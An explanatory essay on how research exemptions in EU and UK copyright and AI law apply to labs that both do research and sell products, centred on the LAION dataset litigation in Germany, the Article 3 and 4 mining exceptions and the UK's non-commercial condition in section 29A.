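# Research exemptions in AI law when labs do research and sell products

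## What research exemptions are for, and how AI labs mix research with business

A research exemption is a legal provision that frees research from a rule that applies to other activities. Copyright, patent and data protection laws contain such provisions, as do newer AI statutes. Statutes use the terms "exemption", "exception" or "limitation", and "carve-out" covers all three. These provisions let researchers copy protected works, reuse personal data, build AI systems outside the usual rules, or probe other people's systems without being sued. The typical beneficiary used to be a university or a public institute. Much AI research now happens in organisations that also sell products made from it, often with the same staff, data and models, which makes it hard to tell who should benefit.

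A German lawsuit over a single photograph shows why it can matter whether an activity counts as research. In the second half of 2021, LAION, a non-profit association, downloaded the photograph's preview image from a stock photo agency's website, which prohibited access by bots and other automated programs. LAION was compiling a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions, which developers can use to train image generators. Its software compared each picture with its caption, discarded the poor matches, and saved only the links and captions of the rest in the dataset. The photographer sued over the copy LAION had made in the process. The German Federal Court of Justice set out these facts in a press release, which CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, published in English as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

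LAION has won twice in Hamburg. The appeal court explained in a December 2025 press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), that two separate exceptions permitted the copy. Both derive from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) on copyright and cover text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text, images or data to find patterns, correlations and other information. Anyone, including a company, can use the general exception unless the rightholder has opted out by reserving the right to mine. For online works, an opt-out counts only if it is machine-readable, and the photographer had not shown that the agency's plain-language notice met that condition in 2021. The research exception has no opt-out, but only research organisations and libraries, museums and similar institutions can use it. The judges found that LAION qualified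 as a research organisation.

Since either exception was enough, LAION's status did not decide the outcome, but it would have if there had been a valid opt-out. In that case, a company would need a licence to download the picture to build a model it sells, while a research organisation could download the same picture for scientific analysis without one. This is because an opt-out does not affect the research exception, as Quintais (2025) explains in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*.

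The company, too, may well be free to train on works if nobody has opted out. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, addressed this in a Hungarian news publisher's suit against Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he called the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. According to the summary in KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thinks training usually falls within the general exception if the developer had lawful access to the works.

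His opinion does not bind the Court, and the photograph case is still open. AFP (2026) reported in *Datensatz für KI-Training* that at the Federal Court's hearing on 3 September 2026, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and left open whether an exception justified it. The decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision may be to refer the dispute to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the German judges as poised to do.

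### Why the law favours research

The economic case for research exemptions is that researchers cannot charge everyone who benefits from their findings. A licence fee that a business would pass on to its customers may therefore stop a study altogether, even one that would reveal that two medicines interact badly. The 2019 directive follows similar reasoning, stating that mining can benefit researchers and, through them, innovation, and that legal doubt would weaken Europe's position as a place to do research. The EU AI Act, the Union's general statute on AI, adds a non-economic reason, the freedom of science.

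Lawmakers have also assumed that research does little harm to the people whose work it draws on. The European Union's directive describes the potential harm to rightholders as "minimal" and rules out compensation for them. Its drafters inferred this minimal harm from the exemption's being limited to "entities carrying out scientific research", so the inference weakens as more kinds of organisation qualify. A linguist who counts verb forms in ten thousand novels takes no readers away from the novelists, but a company that trains an image generator on stock photographs may end up selling pictures to the photo agencies' own customers.

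COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, argued in *Copyright Reform* (2016) that the European Commission left companies out of the mining exemption in its first draft to protect scientific publishers, who were already selling mining licences to life science and pharmaceutical companies. COMMUNIA objected that exempting only research bodies would establish that mining itself needs permission, and would put a wide range of sources out of reach for business.

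The final text partly accommodated them. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, traces the general exception to negotiations after the 2016 proposal, which covered only research organisations. The member states' governments added an optional exception with an opt-out, and the adopted directive made that exception mandatory. Publishers can therefore still sell to companies if they opt out first.

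The remaining argument is about the cost of compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) collects estimates that making a system comply with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 and add as much as 17% to its development costs. The heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A university group of six people on a three-year grant cannot afford that. Many start-ups cannot either, so the argument supports a rule based on size at least as well as it supports one based on research.

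Much of this reasoning does not apply to a hybrid lab, an organisation (or a group of linked organisations) that does research and sells products made from it. A large lab can afford lawyers and auditors, and its sales are what would harm rightholders. The argument from shared knowledge applies better, because a company that publishes a new training method makes it available to rivals and universities, whatever products it sells.

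How much a firm's research benefits others depends on what the firm discloses. Yew and colleagues describe how a firm could claim a research exemption and keep most of the benefit for itself. It could publish without the code needed to repeat the work, or publish results that only a firm with its own hardware can exploit. It could also patent its findings and go to market once competitors had left the field. Yew and colleagues had little evidence of such conduct under the AI Act, which was still new, and argued largely from older episodes in other fields. For example, Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption from international whaling rules. The analogy makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how common the practice will be among AI companies.

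### Three ways to draw the line

A legislator who wants to favour research needs a way to distinguish it from business. Existing statutes do this based on who carries out an activity, its purpose, or what it involves.

Under a status test, an exemption depends on the kind of organisation doing the work. The EU's research exception for text and data mining covers research organisations. These are bodies that do scientific research on a non-profit basis, reinvest all their profits in it, or do it under a public-interest mission recognised by a state. A body loses that status if a company has decisive influence over it, meaning control that could give the company preferential access to the results. With such a test, everyone can know before the copying starts whether an organisation qualifies. However, a qualifying organisation can do work that mainly serves one that does not qualify. Rosati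 expects commercial developers to explore partnerships with research organisations for this reason, since a partnership may free them from having to respect rightsholders' opt-outs. Critics call it data laundering when a research body collects data under an exemption so that a company can use the result.

A purpose test depends on what a particular act is for. Since 2014, British law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, provided the research is non-commercial. A scientist at a company might therefore qualify for a side study, while a professor working on a sponsor's product might not. No court had applied the provision when Rosati wrote in 2025, so it is unclear how much indirect commercial benefit it allows. The purpose can also change after the copying is done, as when a student trains a model for a thesis and founds a company on it a year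 later.

An activity test depends on what someone does, by what method or at what stage, regardless of who they are. The AI Act's main research exclusion is a test of this kind, so it treats Google and a doctoral student alike. Research, testing and development on an AI system stay outside the Act until someone places the system on the market (first supplies it to others in the course of business) or puts it into service (first supplies it for use, or uses it, for its intended purpose). This suits labs that do research and sell products, since they can spend years on development before either event. The exclusion is a poorer fit for academic computer scientists, who often release a model together with the paper about it. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that researchers who publish in this way face considerable uncertainty about their duties.

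Many provisions combine a test of the organisation's status with a test of its purpose. The EU's research exception requires both the right kind of organisation and a scientific purpose. In the German version, a body can qualify as a research organisation by pursuing non-commercial purposes, so its status can depend on its purpose. The first court to rule on LAION focused more on what the association had done with the dataset than on the association's structure, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Under the recitals of the EU's Data Governance Act, a 2022 law on data sharing, research counts whatever the institution's structure or funding, unless a company does it to develop or improve products.

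All of these depend on what "scientific research" means, which European lawmakers have not settled. Stephen Wyber of the library federation IFLA reviewed three decades of EU information law in *Mission without definition no more* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) and found hints about the term's meaning, but no definition. American copyright law mostly avoids the problem by leaving research to fair use, an open-ended defence. Judges weigh four factors, the first of which includes whether the use is commercial.

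### How AI labs are built

Organizations that do AI research take several legal forms. Some are charities or non-profit associations, which have no owners to pay and are funded by donations, grants and gifts of computing time. University labs sit inside public or non-profit institutions but may take company money or share staff with a company. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. Anthropic and the OpenAI company that sells ChatGPT both have this form, and a nonprofit foundation controls the OpenAI company. Large technology companies also run research divisions, such as Google DeepMind, that publish papers while the parent company sells services built on the research.

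An organisation's legal form is a poor guide to whether its staff do research or product work. Yew and colleagues point to firms where one team does both, and to research-only datasets that have ended up in commercial use. Some of that happens by accident, because large organisations struggle to trace where their data came from. In *Discit ergo est*, Mahari and Longpre found that 23% of the supervised training datasets they examined (collections of examples that people prepare specifically to teach a model how to respond) carry licences for research or non-commercial use. A lab whose scientists and product teams share one store of data can break such a licence unintentionally.

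Models also move between research and business. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, in the journal *Nature*, and Google DeepMind opened a free website where scientists could use it for non-commercial work. Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines in partnership with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, uses the model in its own business. A judge applying a status test would find two companies, neither of them a charity, while a judge applying a purpose test would find a scientific paper and a drug pipeline, both based on the same trained model.

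### Five test cases

Five arrangements between research and business put the tests under particular strain.

- A charity builds free datasets with company money. It sells nothing, but its donors can train commercial models on what it gives away.
- A university lab has a company partner that supplies funds, computing or staff. European lawmakers expressly allowed for such partnerships in the 2019 directive, though a partner with control over the research body and first call on its results would be another matter.
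- A nonprofit controls a company that sells models, as at OpenAI. Its mission is charitable and its subsidiary's revenue is commercial, and a judge applying a purpose test has to choose which of them to look at.
- A company's research division publishes papers and open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, under whatever licence. Outside scientists get something they can really use, and the company gets recruits, reputation and future customers.
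- An outside tester takes fees from AI labs to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. It wants a safe harbor, a rule or promise that nobody who meets stated conditions will face a lawsuit, a prosecution or a ban, but its fees make it look more like a contractor than an independent researcher.

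## Who counts as a research organisation in EU copyright law

LAION is a charity that builds free datasets with help from companies, and the Hamburg courts had to decide whether it counts as a research organisation under the 2019 copyright directive.

### Articles 3 and 4 side by side

The research exception is in Article 3 of the directive, and the general exception is in Article 4. Both allow copying for text and data mining without a licence, and every member state must provide them.

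| | Article 3 (research) | Article 4 (general) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations; libraries, museums and similar institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose of the mining | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Rightholder's opt-out | Has no effect | Switches the exception off |
| Contract terms against mining | Have no effect | Can serve as an opt-out |
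| Keeping the copies | Allowed for scientific research | Allowed for as long as the mining requires |

Rosati points out that neither article allows anyone to share the copies with others. A research organisation that mines lawfully can therefore still infringe copyright by publishing the works it mined.

Both exceptions require lawful access. The Munich Regional Court considered this requirement in 2026, when GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, sued Suno, an American company that makes a song generator. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges found that Suno had got round YouTube's download restrictions to take songs. Suno therefore had no lawful access, and no other exception applied.

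A university that did the same might have a better argument. White and Bogataj Jančič explain in *Articles 3-4*, a guide that gives the views of COMMUNIA and the research library association LIBER, that neither contracts nor technical locks can override Article 3. The university could argue that anyone may lawfully play the songs on YouTube, and that the block on downloading is such a lock. How a court would respond is hard to predict. ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era*, a policy paper that draws on interviews with research bodies, heritage institutions and publishers, identifies lawful access as the least clear concept in Article 3. Interviewees were unsure whether it covered subscriptions, licensed collections or even material that is free to read online.

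Research status matters most when a rightholder has opted out, but it also helps when it is unclear whether an opt-out is valid. Courts have disagreed about the form an opt-out must take. Rosati reports that in 2024, judges in Amsterdam and Hungary favoured robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site automated visitors should leave alone, while the Regional Court in Hamburg thought a sentence in ordinary language would be enough. A company that wrongly assumes an opt-out is invalid infringes copyright, a risk research organisations avoid because opt-outs don't bind them.

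The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting copyright opt-outs. Quintais argues that most of this duty does not apply to organisations covered by Article 3 of the Copyright Directive.

### How the directive defines a research organisation

Under the directive's *Article 2 Definitions*, a research organisation can be a university, a research institute or "any other entity". Its primary goal must be scientific research, or education that includes such research. The "primary goal" requirement does not seem intended to be very strict, because recital 12 includes hospitals that do research, and hospitals exist mainly to treat patients.

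The organisation needs to meet only one of the three further conditions: operating on a not-for-profit basis, reinvesting all its profit in research, or having a recognised public-interest mission. An institute can therefore sell software or consultancy and keep its status if it puts all the profit back into research. A loss-making AI start-up might argue that it also qualifies because it spends everything it earns on research. It would have to show that its primary goal was research rather than a product, and it could still lose the status if an investor held a controlling stake.

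The public-interest route does not limit profits. Read literally, it would let a government bring a profit-making laboratory within the exception by recognising its mission. According to recital 12, public funding, national laws and public contracts can all be signs of such recognition.

Under the directive's wording, a company's decisive influence disqualifies a research organisation only if the company also has preferential access to the results. If a drug company pays a university for an early look at one project's results, it has preferential access but does not control the university, so the university should still count as a research organisation. Recital 11 supports this reading, since it says that research organisations should still benefit from the exception when they work with private partners and may use those partners' technical tools. Rosati infers from the recital that the research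 organisation has to do the mining itself, and that the exception does not cover a partner that does it instead.

Recital 12 gives shareholders and members as examples of those who might have decisive influence. That would usually rule out a technology company's research subsidiary, even one that publishes all its papers, because the parent owns it and can see the results first. A research division that is not a separate legal entity would usually not qualify either, because it is part of a company whose primary goal is business.

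Article 3 does not require the research to be non-commercial. Rosati contrasts it with the optional research exception in the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which applies only as far as a non-commercial purpose justifies the use. Rosati thinks the end goal of the research may not matter in itself under Article 3. Much commercial research still falls outside Article 3 because the companies doing it are not research organisations.

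Section 60d of the German Copyright Act replaces the directive's condition of working without profit with one of pursuing "non-commercial purposes", in CEPIC's translation. An association that relies on this condition has to show that its work serves non-commercial purposes, whereas under the directive it would have to show that it does its research without profit. As in the directive, an organisation can instead qualify by reinvesting all its profits or by having a recognised public-interest mission. Individual researchers can use the section too, but only for non-commercial purposes.

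A non-profit association that mines texts to improve a sponsor's product may satisfy the directive's test but fail the German one in section 60d. Rosati considers it uncontroversial that terms like "research organisation" have a single meaning throughout the EU, and Quintais argues that they should. If the Court of Justice agrees, German judges will have to interpret section 60d to fit the directive.

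### LAION in the Hamburg courts

The photographer, Robert Kneschke, asked for an injunction against LAION, whose stated purpose is to promote research and education. LAION had built its dataset, LAION-5B, from an American dataset that listed image addresses and descriptions. Companies then used LAION-5B. Stability AI, for example, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

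Kneschke lost in the Regional Court on 27 September 2024. A Dutch law journal's annotation, *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), calls the ruling Europe's first on the two mining exceptions. The judges considered only the making of the dataset, which they separated from the later training and use of models. They held that LAION was doing non-commercial research, even if companies later trained commercial models on the dataset. Some members of LAION did paid work for such companies, but the judges did not attribute the companies' activities to LAION.

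LAION's research status was crucial in that ruling because the judges suggested that the photo agency's notice was probably a valid opt-out, in which case the general exception would not have applied.

The appeal court took a different view of the notice on 10 December 2025. It accepted that an agency's opt-out can count as the photographer's own, but the plain-language notice did not mention text and data mining. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the judges thought software would have had to interpret the text to discover that it ruled out mining, which no software could do in 2021.

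Kneschke replied that tools like ChatGPT can read such a notice. The judges answered that only the technology available at the time of the download counted. He also argued that someone could easily have written a suitable program in 2021, but raised this too late for the court to consider. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* gives the fullest account of these exchanges.

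The judges relied on the date and left open whether the same notice would count as machine-readable on a website today. If it does, every company that collects data from the web may have to obey many similar notices in terms of service that it could have ignored in 2021. Research organisations could still ignore them, so research status could become more valuable.

The judges' reasons for treating LAION as a research organisation indicate how much help a charity can accept from companies. Donations and outside funding do not by themselves make its work commercial. The judges did not find decisive influence in a gift of computing power or a payment of $5,000 for access to data, because neither gave a company structural control over LAION's research agenda. Some members worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI, but this would have mattered only if they had controlled LAION as their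 employers' representatives, which Kneschke had not proved.

Even if the $5,000 payment had bought a company preferential access, LAION would have lost its status only if that company also had decisive influence over it.

The finding on computing power is more open to question. An AI project may depend on donated processors that it could not afford to rent. The donor has no vote in the association but can end the project by withdrawing the processors, and the people who run the association may choose their next project with that in mind. A test of structural control will probably miss this kind of influence.

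### The dispute over LAION's status

Rosati criticised the 2024 judgment before the appeal court ruled, arguing among other things that no public authority had formally recognised LAION as a research organisation. In Rosati's view, an organisation cannot qualify just by declaring a non-profit mission and then pursuing private interests, or just by receiving public grants.

As worded, the directive does not require every research organisation to be recognised by a member state. Recognition is part of the public-interest route, and an organisation can take the not-for-profit route instead. The concern behind the objection is more persuasive, because anyone can found an association and put "research" in its statutes. A court should therefore check what the association really does and for whom.

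Rosati also doubts that making a dataset is scientific research. On this view, indiscriminately scraping material and assembling it into a dataset for others to use in training generates no new knowledge. The appeal judges disagreed and classed LAION's work as applied research, describing it as methodical, verifiable and aimed at later knowledge. They gave weight to its new filtering method, which used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match.

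The court has the better argument on these facts, because LAION tested each pair and published the result for others to examine, rather than only collecting links. But the court defines research broadly. A company's data team can also work methodically towards later knowledge, so keeping companies out depends mostly on the rules on non-profit status and decisive influence.

The court's definition has had some influence outside copyright. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, members of the European Parliament have proposed similar wording for a definition of scientific research in data protection law, including a requirement that research be methodical and systematic.

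Rosati's remaining objection is that the Regional Court considered it irrelevant that a commercial partner's employees held key positions in LAION. The appeal court did address those ties, but it required Kneschke to prove that they amounted to control. An outsider can rarely prove this, because the association and the companies hold the relevant minutes, contracts and messages. In discussing opt-outs, Rosati states a general rule that defendants must prove they meet the conditions of an exception. If the appeal court had applied that rule to decisive influence, LAION would have had to prove its independence.

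In *LAION vs Kneschke* (Open Future, 2024; republished by COMMUNIA), Paul Keller defended the 2024 judgment, mainly because of what the public gains from an open dataset. Artists have searched LAION-5B for their own works and have sued some of the companies that trained on it. Researchers have studied its biases and found images of child sexual abuse in it, which led LAION to remove thousands of entries and release a new version. Keller argues that without LAION, companies would have built private datasets with the same faults, nobody outside could have checked them, and Kneschke could not have known that his picture was in one.

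This is a good reason for the law to protect open datasets, but it does not answer Rosati's question about who controls LAION, because a dataset open to everyone can still cover exactly what one company needs. Openness is relevant to the other half of the test, preferential access, since a company has little of it when everyone can download the dataset on the same day.

Keller also thought that Kneschke had sued the wrong party. Stability AI trains models for profit and could not have relied on research status, so the agency's notice might have ruled out the only exception available to it. A suit against Stability AI looks less promising now that the appeal court has found the notice ineffective for 2021. Keller acknowledged that the company is based outside the EU, which would raise questions about which country's law applies.

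Keller was less sure about datasets that contain the works themselves. LAION-5B holds only links and descriptions, but the web archive Common Crawl includes portions of copyrighted works, and Article 3 does not cover making those portions available. Slovenia and Bulgaria have adopted broader national versions of the article that also cover making mining results available.

### The three-step test

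Even when someone meets all the conditions of an exception, a court must also apply the three-step test from the 2001 copyright directive. The exception may apply only in certain special cases, the use must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and it must not unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests.

The Hamburg appeal court found that LAION's download passed copyright's three-step test. It held that the general exception was specific enough to be a special case, and that copying pictures for internal analysis did not compete with Kneschke's sales and licences. Kneschke argued that future AI models might compete with him, but the judges considered that risk too abstract to rule out a preparatory step, especially as EU lawmakers had wanted to encourage AI development.

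On the rightholder's interests, the judges reasoned that the analysis could not be done without the copy, that LAION was acting for non-commercial purposes, and that Kneschke could have opted out in a valid form. LAION's non-commercial purpose therefore counted in its favour even under the general exception, which is open to any company. A commercial developer could not rely on that reason.

The possibility of opting out cannot justify the research exception in the same way, because opt-outs have no effect under that exception. If a photographer opts out correctly and a research organisation copies the picture anyway, a court would have to rely on the need for the copy, the research purpose and the small harm that lawmakers expected. Those reasons are convincing for a linguist's word counts but less so for a dataset whose main users train image generators, at least if the court considers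 later uses. The Hamburg judges considered only the making of the dataset.

### The Federal Court of Justice

The appeal court allowed a further appeal because the case raised questions of fundamental importance. heise's *AI Training* notes that such an appeal reviews points of law and does not reopen all the facts. The findings about LAION's donors and members are therefore likely to stand, and the judges can decide whether those findings legally amount to decisive influence.

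At the hearing on 3 September 2026, the lawyers argued about whether LAION had done any text and data mining. Kneschke's lawyer said that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called this a model example of data mining, because it produced the information that a picture and its description matched. According to AFP's report, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge stressed that the case concerned only the dataset and that later training made no difference.

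If Kneschke wins this point, LAION's status will be irrelevant, because both exceptions cover only mining. But the legal definitions of mining don't support him. The German one expressly includes the automated analysis of a single work, and the directive's covers "any automated analytical technique" and sets no minimum amount of data.

The decision reportedly due on 17 December may not settle who counts as a research organisation. If the judges agree that the general exception covered the download, they can dismiss the appeal without discussing LAION's status. They may also refer questions to the Court of Justice, but these could be only about opt-outs or the meaning of mining.

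### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice already has a case about generative AI before it, in which the Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. A Hungarian court referred four questions, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible. He cited the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the articles, and reasoned that the publishers' right covers "online use" of press publications, which does not include training. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises his advice.

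Szpunar considered that training a language model involves copying protected works, and that the general exception covers this copying. He based his view of the exception on the exception's wording, context and purpose, and found that the three-step test did not require a different conclusion. He cautioned that he might refine some of his views on hypothetical matters in later cases.

Rosati takes the narrower view that mining can be part of training but is not all of it. A few months earlier, Quintais thought it largely accepted that the definition of mining includes the training needed to develop AI models, though perhaps not every act of copying involved. The Hamburg appeal court had also taken the broad view. It pointed out that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs from mining, which would make little sense if the mining exceptions had nothing to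 do with training.

If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's view, research organisations will need their special status mainly for works with an opt-out, and for works covered by contracts that forbid mining or technical locks that prevent it. The advantage will grow as more publishers opt out. For example, the status might let a university that wants to train on newspapers build a corpus without negotiating with each publisher.

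Like Google, research organisations that build models would be worse off if the Court held that training is not text and data mining. Articles 3 and 4 use the same definition of mining, so neither would cover training. A university could still collect and analyse works under Article 3, but it would need a licence or a different exception to train a model on them.

Being a research organisation would not protect a lab from claims over its chatbot's answers. Szpunar thinks an answer may infringe the publisher's right if it reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The mining exceptions cover copies made for analysis, but in Rosati's reading they do not cover communicating the results. A university that offered a news chatbot to the public would therefore face the same claim as a company.

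The European Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive, so lawmakers could clarify the definition before the judges do. But EARE (2026), a research and innovation coalition that relies on the exceptions, has asked the Commission to improve how they work in practice rather than propose new legislation.

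## What counts as a non-commercial purpose

The United Kingdom left the EU without adopting the 2019 copyright directive, so British researchers can mine texts without a licence even if they do not belong to a research organisation. Their research must instead have a non-commercial purpose, a condition that comes from an older EU law.

That law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), which contains the condition in Article 5(3)(a), its optional exception for teaching and scientific research. Under recital 42, whether an activity is non-commercial depends on the activity "as such", and an institution's structure and funding are "not the decisive factors". Rosati concludes that even a private school run for profit could benefit from the exception if its particular use of a work were non-commercial. By the same logic, a public university can fall outside the exception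 if its use is commercial.

Section 29A of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* allows whole works to be copied for text and data mining, but only if non-commercial research is the "sole purpose" of the analysis. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable, and contract terms that forbid the copying are unenforceable. Passing the copies to someone else, or using them for another purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner agrees.

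Neither law defines "non-commercial", and Rosati notes that no national court has yet asked the Court of Justice what it means.

### When a product comes later

The closest British precedent is *Controller of HM Stationery Office & Anor v Green Amps Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2007), a case about digital maps. A wind energy company found a university login that a student employee had left on its computers and used it to download maps of the whole of Great Britain, for which a licence would have cost more than £16,000 a year. The company relied on section 29 of the Act, which permits fair dealing with works for non-commercial research, and argued that the mapping software it was building was still in research and development.

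The judge rejected this because the company's own report described the software as part of a "Commercial Tool Kit" for putting up turbines. He quoted the copyright textbook *Copinger*, which presumes that research falls outside the exception if someone contemplates or intends, at the time of the research, an ultimate use with some commercial value. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, as the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn reported in *OS Map Copyright Infringement* (2008).

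*Green Amps* was an easy case because the company had written plans for its product and had taken the maps covertly, and its managing director argued the case in the High Court without a lawyer. The ruling is good authority that a planned product does not become non-commercial because it is still in development. It is a weaker guide to products that nobody has planned yet, although the word "contemplates" could cover a researcher who has only thought of one.

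Rosati takes the stricter view that research would lose the exception if its purpose were even indirectly or potentially commercial, or if someone used the results commercially, for example to train a commercial model. Rosati bases part of the argument on rulings about the right to communicate works to the public. The Court of Justice found that hotels, a pub and a rehabilitation centre were seeking profit when they transmitted works on their premises, because this helped attract customers. By analogy, a company that mines texts for a freely available paper might have a commercial purpose if the paper brings in business.

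The analogy is loose. In those cases the profit motive helped the Court decide whether the copyright owner's right covered the act, whereas recital 42 concerns an exception and focuses on the research activity itself. The 2001 directive's private copying exception also has stricter wording, requiring ends that are "neither directly nor indirectly commercial", while its research exception refers only to a non-commercial purpose. Lawmakers could have used the longer phrase in both places if they had wanted to exclude research with indirect commercial benefits.

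The strict view would also leave very little AI research within the exception, since almost any method for training or testing models could be worth money one day. If later use of the results counts, a doctoral student's copying could become unlawful because a company applied the thesis's findings, even though the student could neither foresee nor prevent this.

The alternative is to judge the purpose when the researcher makes the copy. The Intellectual Property Office, the UK agency responsible for copyright, takes this approach in its guide for researchers, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014). Under the guide, researchers may commercialise the outputs of their mining if their original purpose was solely non-commercial. The law firm Bristows agrees in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023), but thinks the exception probably would not apply if the researchers already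 intended to commercialise the outputs when they did the mining. Bristows also treats indirect economic advantages as commercial, so its disagreement with Rosati is mainly about timing.

The wording of section 29A supports the Intellectual Property Office's view that later commercial use of the results does not make the original copying unlawful. The main condition concerns the reason for making the copy, and a separate subsection prohibits using the copies for anything else. That subsection would be largely redundant if later commercial use of the results made the original copying unlawful anyway.

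On this reading, if a student's thesis model unexpectedly becomes the basis of a company, the student has not infringed copyright by doing the thesis work. The company could not train a new model on the same copies without permission. It is less clear whether the company could sell the old model, which may depend on whether the model contains copies of the works. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the court in *Getty Images v Stability AI* held that an image generator was not an infringing copy because there was no evidence that it contained the relevant works. That ruling was under appeal when the report came out in March 2026. RELX, which publishes journals, wants official guidance to make clear that anyone who commercialises a model trained under section 29A needs licences first.

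Know-how is easier to reuse, because copyright does not protect facts or methods. A researcher who learns how to filter training data in a non-commercial project can later apply the method to a product. But if the employer had planned this from the start, the project would also have had a commercial purpose.

The main weakness of judging the purpose at the time of copying is that the original purpose is hard to prove. Bristows expects a judge to want fairly compelling evidence of it, but says that how to provide that evidence is "anyone's guess". A dated research plan or grant application would help, but would not rule out an unwritten commercial aim. Some universities avoid the problem by giving cautious advice. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* tells researchers that the exception does not cover mining for any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose.

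### The university lab and the company research division

The Intellectual Property Office considers three situations that are common in AI research. It thinks contract research by a university for an outside company is unlikely to qualify. A researcher in a department that a company partly funds is likely to qualify, provided that the researcher chooses the topics, can publish freely and has a non-commercial purpose. The Office considers research by a company "very unlikely" to qualify. This guidance does not bind the courts, but it is consistent with recital 42 because it gives more weight to the purpose of the research than to who pays for it.

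When a university lab has a company partner, whether the purpose is non-commercial depends largely on the partner's role in the project. Researchers may not share a sponsor's hope for a product. But if the sponsor sets the research question because it needs the answer for a product, the purpose is hard to describe as non-commercial. Many partnerships fall between these cases. If company engineers and doctoral students train one model for both a paper and the company's search service, for example, section 29A does not cover the copying because non-commercial research is not the sole purpose.

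The lab also cannot give the copied texts to its partner without the copyright owners' permission, even if the project is entirely non-commercial.

The same joint model might qualify under the EU's research exception, which has no non-commercial condition, if the university did the mining and the company did not control the university. A company's research division is usually not the kind of organisation the EU exception covers, but section 29A is open to anyone, and Bristows accepts that a commercial establishment could in theory mine texts for a non-commercial purpose. A plausible example is a study of how newspapers describe migrants, which the company's scientists publish and no product team requested.

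Releasing an open-weight model is harder to defend as non-commercial, because a company can expect indirect commercial advantages from the release, such as recruits and future customers. If the company expected these when it copied the works, its purpose could count as commercial even if the judge ignored everything that happened later. A shared data store would create a further risk, because the company would infringe copyright as soon as a product team trained on copies that the research division had made under section 29A.

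### Reform in the United Kingdom

When the UK adopted section 29A in 2014, EU law largely ruled out a broader exception. Since the UK left the EU, its government has twice proposed allowing commercial mining as well. Rosati recounts that the government announced an exception for any purpose in 2022 and abandoned the plan in 2023 for lack of support. In December 2024 it began a consultation in which it favoured a general exception with an opt-out, like the EU's.

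The consultation drew 11,520 responses. About 81% preferred to strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases, 10% preferred to leave the law alone, and 3% supported the opt-out exception. Many people sent in template answers circulated by interested organisations, so these figures do not measure public opinion. But AI companies also criticised the opt-out exception, because they expected so many copyright owners to opt out that it would achieve little.

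In its March 2026 report, the government dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred option. It proposed to gather more evidence and said it would not reform copyright until it was confident the changes would meet its objectives. It left section 29A unchanged.

Among other alternatives, the government will consider an exception for science and research. This might allow researchers to copy works to build or use a model as an analytical tool, but not to build one whose output competes with the works, such as a song generator trained on songs. General-purpose models would not qualify. The government gives an example of research that could qualify, which is fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) on a collection of research data. This might lead to scientific discoveries and "new commercial applications", so research could qualify even if a product was likely to follow. It would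 be harder to decide whether the output competed with the works used.

CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggested another approach in its response. Developers could do research and development without licences, but would need them when they entered the market. This would reduce the problem of proof, because market entry is easier to observe than intention. However, a lab that used a model only in its own work might never have to pay, even if the model made its other products much better.

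### Non-commercial terms in private licences

Copyright owners can also set their own purpose test through a licence. Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation that writes standard licences for sharing works, offers a licence for non-commercial use. Version 4.0 defines this as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The word "primarily" makes the licence more lenient than section 29A, which uses the words "sole purpose". A project with a minor commercial aim could comply with the licence and still fall outside the statutory exception.

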